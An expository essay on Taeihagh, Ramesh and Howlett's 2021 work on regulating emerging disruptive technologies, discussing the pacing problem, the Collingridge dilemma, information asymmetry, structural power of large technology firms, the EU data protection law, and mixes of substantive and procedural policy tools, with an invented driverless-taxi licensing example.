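# Taeihagh, Ramesh and Howlett on Regulating Disruptive Technologies

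## The 2021 article and the question it asks

Governments have long regulated products such as medicines, cars and telephones, but this is harder when engineers are still changing the product and nobody yet knows who will use it or what harm it might do. In October 2021 the journal *Regulation & Governance* published a special issue on how governments handle this problem, with an eleven-page introduction by Taeihagh, Ramesh and Howlett (2021), *Assessing the regulatory challenges of emerging disruptive technologies*. They ask in the abstract how governments should respond to technologies that are "still evolving with unclear trajectories", and whether there are general principles for designing the arrangements that govern them.

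Araz Taeihagh and M. Ramesh are at the National University of Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, according to the school's *Our faculty* pages. Taeihagh studies policy design and the governance of new technologies, and wrote an Oxford doctorate on developing policies for socio-technical systems (systems such as transport or energy, in which machines and social arrangements depend on each other). Ramesh, whom the school lists as holding a UNESCO chair in social policy design, has written mostly about health care, pensions and social security in Asia. Michael Howlett is a political scientist at Simon Fraser University in Canada, whose curriculum vitae (Howlett, 2024) lists a doctorate on Canadian forest policy and textbooks written with Ramesh since 1992. All three are interested in policy design, which is the deliberate choice and combination of the tools a government uses to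 pursue a goal, such as licences, taxes and consultations. They apply to AI and blockchain ideas that scholars had already applied to forests, pensions and hospitals.

The article introduces the papers that follow it and does not report an experiment or a survey. The authors' stated aim is to develop "generalizable propositions for governments' responses", which would have to hold for gene editing as well as for cryptocurrencies. Nobody can check such advice the way they would check a measurement. A fair assessment would test whether it fits technologies the authors did not consider, and whether it leads regulators to do anything they would not have done anyway.

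This account of Taeihagh, Ramesh and Howlett's argument rests on the article's abstract, their other writings and an undated policy brief from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy in Singapore. The brief, *Assessing the Regulatory Challenges of Emerging Disruptive Technologies*, starts with the problem of information. Technologies such as AI and blockchain (a shared digital record that many computers keep jointly) are complex and change quickly, so neither officials nor the public can easily find out enough about them. Developers know much more than regulators do (information asymmetry), and nobody knows how the technology will develop or how a rule will work (policy uncertainty). Power is also unequal, and regulation tends to lag behind the technology (the pacing problem). The school advises governments to use substantive tools, such as licences and standards, for risks that regulators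 already know about, and procedural tools, such as consultation with stakeholders, for problems that have not yet appeared. Substantive tools directly affect what firms produce or do, while procedural tools affect how governments make policy. The school also advises governments to write rules that can change as the technology does, and to work with one another on matters such as data privacy and cybersecurity.

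A recommendation to balance innovation and protection is hard to disagree with because it rules out almost nothing. The claim that one mix of tools suits a whole class of technologies is more interesting, though how strong a claim this is depends on which technologies the class includes.

### What counts as disruptive

The word "disruptive" comes from business studies. Bower and Christensen (1995), in *Disruptive Technologies*, began by observing that leading companies often fail when technologies or markets change. Xerox let Canon create the market for small copiers. IBM dominated mainframes but was years late to minicomputers, which were much simpler machines. The resulting definition, as given in *Why and how does the regulation of emerging technologies occur?* (Goyal, Howlett and Taeihagh, 2021), is a technology that first finds a use "at the bottom of a market", then moves rapidly to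 the top and displaces the established businesses.

Hopster (2021), in *What are socially disruptive technologies?*, explains how disruption works. Established firms focus on improving what their customers already value. A newcomer then offers a product that those customers consider worse, but that has a new feature that appeals to a fringe. Small computer disks are the standard example. They did not perform better at first, yet they won a growing share of buyers and eventually exceeded what the original market demanded. By then the newcomer could challenge the established firms with a cheaper, simpler and more convenient product. The poor start is part of the definition, so a product that is better from the start on the qualities customers already value is not disruptive, even if it puts many firms out of business.

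That idea is narrow for a regulator, and Schuelke-Leech (2018) widened it in *A model for understanding the orders of magnitude of disruptive technologies*. A first-order disruption is a change within one market or industry, which is what Bower and Christensen described. A second-order disruption affects many industries and substantially changes social norms and institutions, including organisations, public policies and relationships between people. Goyal and colleagues adopt both terms and write that a first-order disruption can cause a second-order one. Under the two definitions together, a disruptive technology displaces established businesses and may also upset social arrangements, institutions and rules.

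On this definition the displacement is compulsory and the wider upset is optional. For regulators it probably ought to be the other way round, as ride-hailing, autonomous vehicles and general-purpose AI all suggest. (The brief names AI; the other two cases come from the authors' other papers.)

Christensen, Michael Raynor and Rory McDonald argued in the *Harvard Business Review* in December 2015 that Uber was not a disruptor, though it looks like a textbook one, as Hutt (2016) reported for the World Economic Forum. Their reason, in R&D Today's summary, was that Uber built its position in the mainstream market and only afterwards appealed to customers whom the taxi trade had overlooked, which is the reverse of how disruption usually happens. Gans (2015), in *Is Uber disruptive?*, disagreed and put the company in "the disruption bin", noting that its service was not great at first, though perhaps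 only for "a surprisingly short period of time".

That argument is a reasonable one for a business school, but a city council has little reason to care where Uber found its first customers or how good the early rides were. The council's problem was that the new service did not fit rules written for taxis. This second-order disruption is fairly clear, even though the first-order disruption is disputed. Goyal and colleagues cite ride-sharing as a technology that unsettled both commercial and regulatory arrangements.

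Autonomous vehicles fit the market definition even less well. When Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) examined American policy in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, car manufacturers were developing the vehicles themselves, so it was not obvious which established business would go under. A self-driving car also does not look much like a cheap, inferior product for the bottom of the market. Yet in 2018 guidance, the US Department of Transportation proposed to adapt its definitions so that the "driver" of a vehicle could be an automated system. A great deal of traffic law depends on there being a human driver. Goyal and colleagues allow for market disruption that spreads into institutions, but in this case officials were reworking the concept of a driver before any industry had fallen.

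General-purpose AI, meaning systems that people can use for many different tasks, is hard to fit into Bower and Christensen's account of disruption. The National University of Singapore, in an August 2026 feature on Taeihagh's recent work, describes a "self-perpetuating cycle" in which large technology companies own or control most of the leading generative models, so each advance strengthens their position in the market and in politics. If that is right, AI is doing the opposite of what Bower and Christensen described, at least in the technology industry. Hopster points out that whether an innovation is disruptive always depends on the particular product, market or business context. A model that strengthens a cloud-computing company could still easily put a translation agency out of business.

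There is much less doubt about second-order disruption. AI has uses in many industries, which is one of Schuelke-Leech's signs of this kind of disruption. Hopster adds that AI challenges concepts such as agency, personhood and creativity. He also draws on legal scholars who describe how it can leave gaps in the law or make existing rules uncertain or obsolete.

A regulator who waited for proof that a technology had displaced someone would therefore be watching the wrong thing. But the broader notion has no clear boundary. Nearly every successful technology changes some institution, and neither the abstract nor the brief contains a threshold for how much change is enough. Hopster reports that the same legal scholars doubt anyone will ever define disruption precisely. He disagrees and proposes seven criteria for judging how socially disruptive a technology is. Without such criteria, a government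 can call any technology it worries about disruptive, and a principle about all disruptive technologies becomes very hard to refute.

### Emerging is not the same as disruptive

The title of the 2021 article uses both "emerging" and "disruptive", and the authors do not always distinguish between the two. Goyal and colleagues credit Bower and Christensen with a definition of "disruptive or emerging technologies", as though the words were interchangeable. RePEc, an index of economics and policy research, lists eight papers on new technologies directly after the introduction. Four of them have "emerging technologies" in their titles and none has "disruptive". Howlett's curriculum vitae gives the special issue another name, "Regulating Disruptive Industries".

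The words mean different things. Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015), in *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, reviewed the literature on innovation and identified five attributes of emerging technologies: radical novelty, relatively fast growth, coherence over time (enough to speak of a single technology), prominent impact, and uncertainty and ambiguity. Their definition refers to potential impact. In seven of the twelve core articles they reviewed, the impact lay in the future because the technology was unfinished.

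"Emerging" thus describes a technology's stage of development, while "disruptive" describes its effect. A technology can emerge and have little effect, or it can keep disrupting institutions long after it has stopped being new, as with writing and the printing press, Hopster's historical examples of technologies that changed how people think. Ride-hailing is now familiar and well understood, so any trouble it still causes regulators is not mainly due to uncertainty about how it will develop.

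The problem Taeihagh and colleagues describe arises only when a technology is both unfinished, which creates the uncertainty, and disruptive, which creates the stakes. But by Bower and Christensen's definition, no one can confirm a disruption until the newcomer has moved up the market, and by then the technology has largely finished emerging. Calling a technology both emerging and disruptive is therefore a forecast. Regulators will sometimes forecast disruption from technologies that come to little, and will sometimes fail to foresee it from technologies that do prove disruptive. Any general principle for governing this class of technologies has to work for officials who cannot yet be sure what belongs in it.

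### The papers behind the introduction

The eight papers deal with data protection, cybersecurity, cryptocurrencies, human control of autonomous systems, the Internet of Things (everyday devices with network connections), CRISPR gene editing, legal test zones for innovative products, and the risks of genetically engineered organisms, including gene drives, which spread an engineered trait through a wild population. The count of eight is based on subject, because RePEc's list continues into papers about private governance without a break. The papers cover a good range of technologies but seem to cover a narrower range of governments. The data protection paper is about the European Union, the human control paper is about the United States, and the gene-editing paper compares the two. Taeihagh and colleagues say their questions face policymakers around the world, but those three papers may not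 reflect the situation of a ministry with few specialists and little leverage over foreign technology companies.

Two of the papers share an author with the introduction, and both complicate its questions. Firlej and Taeihagh's paper is relevant to whether there are general principles. They trace one principle, that humans should keep control over autonomous systems, through American defence and transport policy, and find that officials turned it into quite different requirements for weapons and for cars. They conclude that detailed rules and standards "differ across domains, applications, and sectors". There can still be general principles, but only as questions that every regulator has to answer, such as how much control a person should keep and at what point. People who know the sector still have to provide the answers.

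Goyal and colleagues study how governments do respond, whereas the introduction is concerned with how they should. They trace how the European Union adopted its law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation. They find that the timing and design of the rules depended on technology, problem, policy and politics converging, helped by people who pushed the proposal when they saw an opportunity. The European Commission had a full draft in January 2012, but opponents, notably technology companies, nearly sidelined the issue the following year.

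## Why disruptive technologies are hard to regulate

The policy brief on Taeihagh and colleagues' article lists four difficulties: slow rules, information asymmetry, policy uncertainty and unequal power. It helps to consider them separately, because solving one can leave the others in place. For example, a ministry that made rules twice as fast would still not know what a company had found in its private tests. Even if it had read every test result, it might still rely on that company to run its computers.

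### The pacing problem

In 2009, the business writer Larry Downes stated the pacing problem as a law of modern life: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Adam Thierer quotes this in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), a post on the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front, and notes that Downes mostly welcomed the gap.

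The lag causes harm because a rule has to describe the thing it governs. If the product changes while legislators negotiate, the finished rule may describe something that firms no longer sell. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than a hundred experts, gives a good example. Some governments decide which AI models need extra precautions based on how much computing power went into training them. Developers have since learned to improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it works on an answer, so a model can become more capable without crossing the threshold. The rule still works as written, but it measures computing power used in training, which matters less than it did.

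Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, use ChatGPT to illustrate the pacing problem. OpenAI released it in late 2022, and within months people were using it in schools, law and health care, before most institutions had a policy on it. Italy, however, quickly imposed a temporary ban over privacy concerns. It could do so because it already had a privacy law that applied. It did not have to wait for a new rule, which would more or less by definition have come late.

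### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a different difficulty. He argued that society can control a technology in its early stages but does not yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

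Collingridge's dilemma seems distinct from the pacing problem, though Thierer regards it as a restatement of that problem with more emphasis on its social causes. The pacing problem is the gap between the speed of technological change and the speed of lawmaking, so a fast enough legislature would close it. A legislature that could pass any law overnight would still face Collingridge's dilemma. At first it would not know what to prohibit, and by the time it knew, twenty years later, firms and cities would be organized around the technology. The dilemma also applies to technologies that develop slowly enough for lawmakers to keep up. Nuclear power stations take years to plan and build, yet Collingridge considered nuclear power the clearest case of his dilemma, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*.

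Control becomes expensive through what Collingridge called entrenchment, as people invest in a technology, adjust their habits to it and acquire an interest in keeping it. He used "control cost" for the cost of correcting a mistaken decision, and thought it highest for technologies with long lead times, very large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure. Those same features often make a technology cheap to run at scale. He therefore focused mainly on which technologies to choose, and advised keeping several options open and preferring the one with low fixed costs where the control cost is unknown. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars constantly cite the dilemma but engage much less with the rest of his work. They also point out that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology or how those people would get a say.

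History is kinder than the starkest version of the dilemma would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that new technologies often do harm through familiar channels, such as smoke, waste or energy use, which officials can predict without understanding the invention itself. "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements." Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road and then made manufacturers clean them up. Estimated American deaths from respiratory illness due to coal-fired power fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 because of tighter controls, and few technologies are more entrenched than coal. (The remaining 13,200 deaths a year also give some idea of what late control costs.)

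According to the same article, societies have managed some kinds of risk less well, including risks with newly discovered causes, risks that depend heavily on how people respond to an invention, and capabilities that are "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined". AI seems to fit this description, and blockchain probably does too, so the record on cars and coal may be a poor guide to the technologies in the brief.

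### Information asymmetry and policy uncertainty

Information asymmetry and policy uncertainty both leave regulators without knowledge they need, but disclosure would solve only the first problem. Developers can tell regulators what they know, but policy uncertainty involves facts that nobody knows, including the developers.

Bengio and colleagues write that AI developers know which data they trained a model on, what safety problems arose during development, and how the model did on internal tests, while outsiders do not. Companies have some legitimate reasons for secrecy, including security and trade secrets. Outsiders cannot easily rebuild a model to check, because the cost of training the leading ones has grown by about 3.5 times a year since 2020. A regulator who wants to set a safety standard must therefore ask the firm what is achievable, and later whether it has achieved it. More documents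 would help only up to a point, since many regulators lack the expertise to audit these systems, as Currie and colleagues note. Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, thinks regulators most need good people with the background to understand new technologies.

Regulators would face policy uncertainty even if firms were completely honest. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as the more reliable models on standard tests. A developer could have given a regulator all of those scores without revealing the problem.

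Rules can add uncertainty by changing the technology they govern. Goyal and colleagues mention German feed-in tariffs, which guaranteed payments to producers of solar electricity. The tariffs caused solar technology to develop in ways the government had not foreseen, so it often had to change the policy. In ordinary rule-making, officials estimate costs and benefits in advance. For the German tariffs, that estimate would have had to include the policy's effects on an industry that barely existed before it.

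### Structural power

The brief refers to "structural power dynamics" but does not define them. Political scientists generally use "structural power" for the influence a firm has because others depend on what it supplies, whether or not it lobbies. *Infrastructural Capture*, from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, describes how this can work in the United States. Large technology firms provide the computing and digital infrastructure on which the federal government runs. They can use the government's dependence on them to shape the next round of policy and purchasing, which deepens that dependence.

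Taeihagh (2023), in *Addressing Policy Challenges of Disruptive Technologies*, links the problem to winner-takes-all markets, in which a few companies dominate and stifle competition. Consumers then have less choice, and the dominant firms may gain influence over standard-setting organisations. Officials with limited expertise tend to borrow technical standards from these organisations, so a company that shapes a standard can also shape the law without lobbying ministers directly.

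Structural power differs a little from regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated industry, an outcome the economist George Stigler considered predictable. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) attributes capture to a few large firms caring intensely about a rule while millions of consumers care slightly. Capture can also work through the industry's superior expertise, which makes information asymmetry part of the mechanism. Structural power does not depend on ignorance, since a government can understand its cloud-computing contract perfectly and still be unable to leave it.

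Taeihagh's recent work emphasizes power more than the brief does. In *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2026) propose that the largest technology companies are a new kind of political actor. Most lobbies work on their own industry's issues, while these firms influence how people define problems, which solutions look practical and what technology is available. Taeihagh told the National University of Singapore that he and his colleagues had expected more clashes between firms and governments but found something closer to "symbiosis", as governments adopted the firms' AI tools. He also said public backlash can still stop the companies. The "super policy entrepreneur" is an ideal type, a deliberately simplified model, so the paper does not measure how often the firms win.

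### Why the usual tools fit poorly

Governments mostly regulate by giving firms orders and punishing those that disobey (command and control), or by making harmful conduct more expensive and useful conduct cheaper (incentives). Taeihagh, Ramesh and Howlett argue that both approaches are "ill-equipped" for disruptive technologies because information is lacking and the technologies are networked.

Taeihagh, Ramesh and Howlett do not spell out their reasoning, but it is not hard to reconstruct. To forbid conduct, officials must describe it, and to tax harm, they must measure and price it. A ban or tax must also apply to somebody. For smoke from a factory chimney, that is the factory's owner. When an AI system gives someone harmful advice, the cause may lie with the company that trained the model, the firm that built an application on it, the business that deployed it or the user.

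Even so, the claim is too broad if it covers every new technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks* credits much of the environmental progress of the past forty years to these same tools, and some of the technologies involved were new at the time. The tools worked because officials understood the pollutant. Orders and taxes fail when officials don't understand how the harm comes about, and a technology's novelty is only a rough guide to whether they do.

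### What the 2026 list adds

Bengio and colleagues list ten challenges in four categories: gaps in scientific understanding, information asymmetries, market failures, and problems of institutional design and coordination. Their list covers only general-purpose AI, but it overlaps considerably with the brief. Both include information asymmetry and the pacing problem, which is one of the ten challenges. The scientific gaps give specific examples of policy uncertainty, since developers cannot reliably train a model to behave as they intend, explain its outputs or predict its behaviour from tests.

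Market failure is the main addition. A company that delays a release for further testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, and much of the harm from a bad product may fall on people who never bought it. Governments face a similar temptation if they think other countries are taking fewer precautions. A firm could have a reason to release a product early even if it knew exactly how dangerous the product was and told the regulator, so the problem doesn't depend on ignorance or slowness. Bengio and colleagues also point out that a few models now support applications in many industries, so one fault can spread to all of them at once.

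Bengio and colleagues derive an "evidence dilemma" from the gaps in knowledge. A government that acts on weak evidence may adopt useless or harmful rules, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people exposed to harm. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but Collingridge worried that delay would make the technology too expensive to change. The evidence dilemma would exist even if a government could change the technology cheaply at any time, because people could be hurt while it waited. Bengio and colleagues also warn that early action can entrench ineffective rules, so regulation can become as hard to undo as the technology.

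The ten challenges leave out the political power of developers. This omission matters if Taeihagh is right about how the problem will develop, because better evidence does little to help a government that cannot risk offending its supplier.

### Was speed the obstacle? The EU's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) looks like a clear example of the pacing problem. The European Union began debating its previous data protection law in 1990 and adopted it in 1995. Search engines, smartphones, social networks and cloud computing spread afterwards, but the GDPR did not pass until 2016. If slow lawmaking was the main obstacle, we should find that officials struggled to keep their drafts up to date.

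Goyal and colleagues examined that history using the multiple streams framework, which the American political scientist John Kingdon devised to explain why governments take up some issues and ignore others. Kingdon described three fairly independent streams. In the problem stream people come to see some condition as needing attention, in the policy stream specialists develop possible solutions, and the politics stream consists of things like party ideology, lobbying and the public mood. Change becomes possible when a "policy entrepreneur", someone who invests effort in promoting a proposal, uses a moment of opportunity to join the streams together. Goyal and colleagues added a technology stream, which covers the development and spread of the technology and the people who want it to spread. They then proposed a pair of hypotheses for each of Kingdon's streams:

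- **Problem:** regulation is more likely if a technology changes social conditions in a way that people see as a problem, and less likely if scientific uncertainty or public attitudes to the technology keep the two apart.
- **Policy:** it is more likely if technological change makes a particular solution more workable, and less likely if the available solutions seem impractical, too expensive or unacceptable.
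- **Politics:** it is more likely if technological change makes a government more able or willing to act, and less likely if the balance of interests is against it.

To test these, they found nearly 500 academic publications on EU data protection in one database and about 1,000 news articles in another. They kept the publications that dealt with how the law was made, then used a method called process tracing, sorting the events by stream and arranging them chronologically.

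Technological change created the problem. It was unclear how the 1995 law applied to cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors, partly because a site could store them on the visitor's computer and needed no equipment in Europe. National authorities interpreted the law differently, and critics accused Ireland of leniency to attract investment. But the solutions were ready fairly early. A working party of national data protection authorities had proposed several of the main new elements by 2009, and other elements extended rights in the 1995 law. Viviane Reding, the EU's justice commissioner, opened a review in May 2009, and the Treaty of Lisbon soon provided a firmer legal basis.

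Members of the European Parliament proposed nearly 4,000 amendments to the 2012 draft, most of them reportedly at the request of Silicon Valley companies. In June 2013 Reding could only insist that the new law must not be weaker than the old one. Soon afterwards newspapers published Edward Snowden's leaks about American and British surveillance, which made privacy hard to ignore. The technology industry was also divided. European telecommunications companies already had to follow stricter privacy rules and wanted their internet rivals to face the same ones.

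One episode shows how firms can use information asymmetry to resist regulation. A Facebook director questioned whether the proposed "right to be forgotten" could work, and a parliamentary committee called it impractical. In May 2014 the European Court of Justice ordered Google to remove certain personal search results on request, and Google was doing so before the end of June. The objection therefore did not hold for search engines, though other kinds of company might have found the right harder to implement.

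Goyal and colleagues credit the law's timing and design partly to policy entrepreneurs, meaning the working party, Reding, and Jan Albrecht, who steered the text through Parliament. The evidence on design is good, because the working party's ideas appear in the final text. The evidence on timing is weaker, because the timing also depended on Snowden's leaks, which the entrepreneurs did not control. Goyal and colleagues also chose a case in which regulation succeeded, so they cannot show how often equally energetic people fail. Still, the case is strong evidence that speed is not the main obstacle. Faster drafting would have saved little of the four years after 2012, which were spent mostly on opposition and bargaining.

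### Scholars who reject the pacing problem

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objects to the metaphor of a race between law and technology because it treats both as things whose progress can be measured. She finds four legal problems behind the metaphor. A technology may need a special law, it may be unclear how existing rules apply, those rules may cover too much or too little, or the reason for a rule may have disappeared. Only some inventions cause any of these problems (the electric can opener, for example, did not), and nobody thinks legislators should have written railway law before railways existed. Her list is more useful to an official than the word "lag", because clarifying an old rule is very different from writing a new one.

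Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes much further and argues that however fast technology moves, "the law must not chase it", because general rules on contracts, negligence and crime already apply to new inventions. Dickinson also argues that legislators cannot gather the knowledge they would need, that large technology firms will capture whatever process they set up, and that the resulting rules will be slow to change. Taeihagh and colleagues raise largely the same difficulties, but as reasons to regulate differently rather than less. *The Value of Waiting*, from the American think tank AEI, adds an argument from finance: not passing a bill preserves the option to act later with better information. The United States already has more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI.

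The European case gives Dickinson some support. The court ruled against Google under the 1995 law, two years before the new one passed. But even with a general law, Europe's national authorities could not agree on what it meant for new technologies.

The best reply is that general law handles some harms badly. A lawsuit comes after the injury, and the victim has to show who caused it. Bengio and colleagues report that harms from AI are often difficult to trace to a particular design decision, partly because developers do not publish full information about how they manage risk. Waiting to regulate is also useful only while regulators can still act, and Collingridge argued that they tend to lose that ability over time. Regulators acted very late on coal and still saved thousands of lives a year, but they might lose the chance to control a gene drive almost at once, because it could spread through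 a wild population before any court had heard a case.

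## Combining rules with ways of making policy

A government that cannot wait for good evidence needs tools that will do some good even if its early guesses are wrong. The policy brief on Taeihagh and colleagues' article recommends combining substantive tools for known risks with procedural tools for emerging ones. The usefulness of this advice depends on whether officials can tell the two kinds of tool apart and whether each kind suits the risks the brief assigns to it.

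### Substantive and procedural tools

*Procedural policy tools in theory and practice* (Bali et al., 2021), co-written by Howlett and Ramesh, defines a substantive tool as one that affects, "directly or indirectly", the goods and services that a society produces or consumes. A licence affects who may produce something, a ban affects what they produce, and a product standard affects its quality. Other tools, such as a fixed taxi fare or a warning label, affect the buyer.

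A procedural tool is a technique "designed to affect how a policy is formulated and implemented". A minister might appoint an advisory committee to bring new people into a decision, or a commission of inquiry to bring in new ideas. Freedom of information laws are procedural too, and so are sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless legislators renew it.

Substantive and procedural tools depend on each other. Value added tax, for example, is a substantive tool, but it cannot operate until somebody has used procedural tools to set the rate, decide which goods are exempt and work out how to share the revenue between jurisdictions.

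Bali and colleagues also write that procedural tools affect outcomes less directly than substantive ones. But directness cannot distinguish the two if substantive tools may also work indirectly. A better test is whether the tool acts on goods and services, as substantive tools do, or on how policy is made and run, as procedural tools do.

Disclosure rules are hard to classify even on that test. A label on dangerous goods is substantive and a freedom of information law is procedural, yet both make somebody reveal information. They differ in who uses that information. A shopper reads the label and buys something else, while a citizen reads the government record and attends a hearing. A law that made AI developers publish their safety tests would be both kinds of tool, because both customers and campaigners would read the results.

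A duty to report incidents is harder still. Howlett, Kim and Weaver (2005), in *Assessing Instrument Mixes*, classify tools by their purpose and by the resource that the government mainly relies on:

| Resource | Substantive tools | Procedural tools |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Advice, training, reporting | Releasing or withholding information |
| Authority | Regulation, licences | Advisory committees, treaties |
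| Money | Grants, loans, user charges | Funding for interest groups |
| Organisation | Public enterprises, policing | Commissions of inquiry, reorganising government |

Reporting is in the substantive column, but its effect looks more procedural. When a firm reports a near miss, its product stays the same, but the regulator knows more the next time it revises a rule.

The history of the table explains some of the difficulty. The four resources come from the political scientist Christopher Hood, who in 1986 also separated tools that change society ("effectors") from tools that detect changes in it ("detectors"), such as a duty to report incidents. When Howlett adapted the scheme in 2000, he merged effectors with detectors and instead divided tools into substantive and procedural ones. This was unfortunate for regulating new technologies, because regulators who do not know what might go wrong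 badly need detectors. A government could fully follow the hybrid recommendation, with strict licences and regular consultations, and still have no good way of noticing an accident.

### From single tools to mixes

Howlett's 2000 article was about the "hollow state", a government that has handed much of its work to outside bodies. Kim (2006), in *Procedural Policy Instrument Choice Dynamics Between Political Delegitimation and Advisory Committee Creation*, a master's project that Howlett supervised, explains that governments that had contracted out their services could no longer shape them as directly, so they increasingly added procedural tools to coordinate the organisations now involved. Howlett also proposed that governments do this when they lose public trust. In his theory, critics start to attack how the government makes decisions as well as the decisions themselves, and the government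 then changes who takes part to win back support.

Kim tested the theory on the US departments of agriculture and transportation from 1997 to 2004. If it was right, new advisory committees should have followed periods of high disapproval of the president or bad coverage in trade journals. Kim found conflicting evidence and concluded that several of the theory's key assumptions had to change.

Howlett's theory treated procedural tools as a way to gain consent, whereas the brief recommends them as a way to gain foresight. But a committee that a minister appoints to calm critics may be bad at finding a technology's problems, particularly if finding them would upset people again.

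The wider study of policy design also began with single tools. In 1964 the economist Étienne Kirschen and his colleagues listed well over 40 that European governments used in economic policy. Scholars also looked for rules for choosing among tools, and Howlett and Rayner's *Patching vs Packaging in Policy Formulation* (2013) reviews the main ones. The oldest came from the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, who suggested in 1952 that a policy should have about as many tools as goals, since redundant tools cost money to run. He expected real policies to be messier, but many of his followers ignored this caveat. Canadian scholars later argued that governments should start with the least coercive tool and move to harsher ones only if people resisted. Howlett and Rayner write that only limited evidence supported these early rules.

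By the 1990s scholars were mostly asking how well a whole mix of policy tools fits together. Some tools undermine each other, as when a government threatens firms with strict commands while asking them to comply voluntarily. Others help each other, as when a government forbids the worst conduct and subsidizes the best.

The ideal was packaging, in which a government designs a complete set of tools from scratch. Governments can seldom do this, because the people who benefit from old tools defend them. Most mixes grow by layering, as officials add new tools without removing the old ones, and the result is often inconsistent. Howlett and Rayner therefore take patching seriously. A government that patches deliberately repairs an existing policy, much as a software company repairs a program it has already sold. Patching probably applies to new technologies more than one might expect, because even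 a driverless taxi operates in a city that already has taxi rules, traffic laws and taxi drivers.

Howlett (2019), in *Procedural Policy Tools and the Temporal Dimensions of Policy Design*, complains that most research has ignored how policymakers deliberately order tools over time, such as by planning to tighten enforcement or reduce consultation as a policy matures. This may be the most important question for technologies that are still changing.

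### The argument for a hybrid

The recommendation takes up one sentence of the brief, but the argument behind it seems to be this:

1. Officials know about some of a technology's risks and not about others.
2. Licences, standards and similar rules suit the risks that officials know about.
3. Consultation and other ways of learning suit the risks that they do not know about.
4. Governments therefore need both.

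Nobody is likely to dispute the first premise. The second needs a qualification, because officials can know about a risk without knowing how to reduce it. Everyone knows a driverless car might hit a pedestrian, but it is much harder to say which test would show that such accidents will be rare enough. Officials can't write a good standard without such a test.

The third premise is the weakest. Consultation by itself does not make anyone safer. At best it reveals a problem that officials can then regulate, and people remain exposed in the meantime. But some substantive tools protect against dangers that nobody has thought of. A city that lets a firm run only fifty cars limits the damage from any fault in them. Consultation can also be the right tool for a risk that officials understand well. Residents and an airport may agree on how loud the planes are but disagree about who should have to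 bear the noise.

Some evidence suggests that procedure helps governments learn. Bali and colleagues describe Adam Hannah's study of Sweden's 1990s pension reform. Hannah argues that a government's first assumptions about how people will respond to a new scheme are likely to be flawed, and that procedural tools let it adjust the scheme without losing public support. Pensions change slowly, however, so the study is only modest evidence that procedure helps with technologies that change every few months.

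The conclusion still seems right, though for a slightly different reason. Governments need both kinds of tool because they often have to use a procedure to identify a risk and then a rule to reduce it.

### An invented example: licensing driverless taxis

In an invented example, a city council is about to license its first driverless taxi service. The council knows that the cars could hit people, so the licence requires a braking test. It also knows that the operator might be unable to compensate the injured, so the licence requires insurance. In case of unforeseen trouble, the council limits the fleet to fifty cars for two years. It also makes the operator report every collision.

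These tools are all substantive, though the reporting duty is again a doubtful case. The council adds two procedural tools. A panel of passengers, disabled residents, taxi drivers and firefighters will meet every three months, and the council may review the licence at any time and change its conditions.

Eight months later, passengers on the panel complain that their journeys are getting longer. The cars have passed every braking test and have hit nobody. But the operator sells advertising on a back-seat screen, so it earns more from slow routes than fast ones. Howlett, Giest and colleagues (2025), in *New policy tools and traditional policy models*, describe this incentive as a real concern about autonomous vehicles, along with how easily their many sensors can collect data.

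The panel cannot prove anything, because the operator holds the trip records and only has to report collisions. The council opens a review and adds a condition requiring the operator to hand over its journey times. These times show that the average trip takes fourteen minutes, when the direct route would take eleven. The council then bans detours except around traffic and sets a fine for breaking the ban.

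The council probably would not have looked at journey times without the panel. The power to change the licence meant that complaints to the panel could lead to action. The reporting duty did not help at first, because the council had written it for a danger it already knew about.

The council set out to keep people safe and now also wants to save them time. Howlett and Ramesh (2022), in *Designing for adaptation*, distinguish static robustness, in which the tools change and the goals stay the same, from dynamic robustness, in which both change. The council needed the dynamic kind. Changing the goals is harder to defend to the operator, which could fairly object that it had promised a safe service and was never told that the service also had to be quick.

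### Capture, delay and vagueness

In a real city the operator would want a seat on that panel, and it would have better data and more staff than any other member. Firms that hold the information may come to dominate consultations. Howlett and colleagues report that public participation tends to favour people who are vocal and easy to recruit, and that moving it online may just give those people another outlet. Their evidence is about citizens, but companies with paid lobbyists presumably have a bigger advantage.

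Dropping consultation would not solve this, because firms also try to shape substantive rules, as technology companies did with the EU's data protection law. A better reply is that some procedural tools help the weaker side. For example, a government can pay for a passengers' group to hire its own expert. Bali and colleagues describe research by Alastair Stark and Sophie Yates on how public inquiries can take control away from policymakers. They also cite Sarah de Vries's study of two large Australian projects, in which local governments used expert information, campaigns and protests to oppose plans the state government supported. The reply works only if the government wants independent critics, and a government that depends on the firm's technology may prefer a compliant committee.

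Known and unknown risks are also hard to sort in advance, since many are somewhere in between. Officials may suspect a danger without being able to measure it, or firms may know about it and keep quiet. Governments could reduce this problem by reclassifying risks as they learn more, but somebody would still have to decide when a risk has become known. A firm that prefers consultation to meeting a standard has a strong incentive to say that more study is needed.

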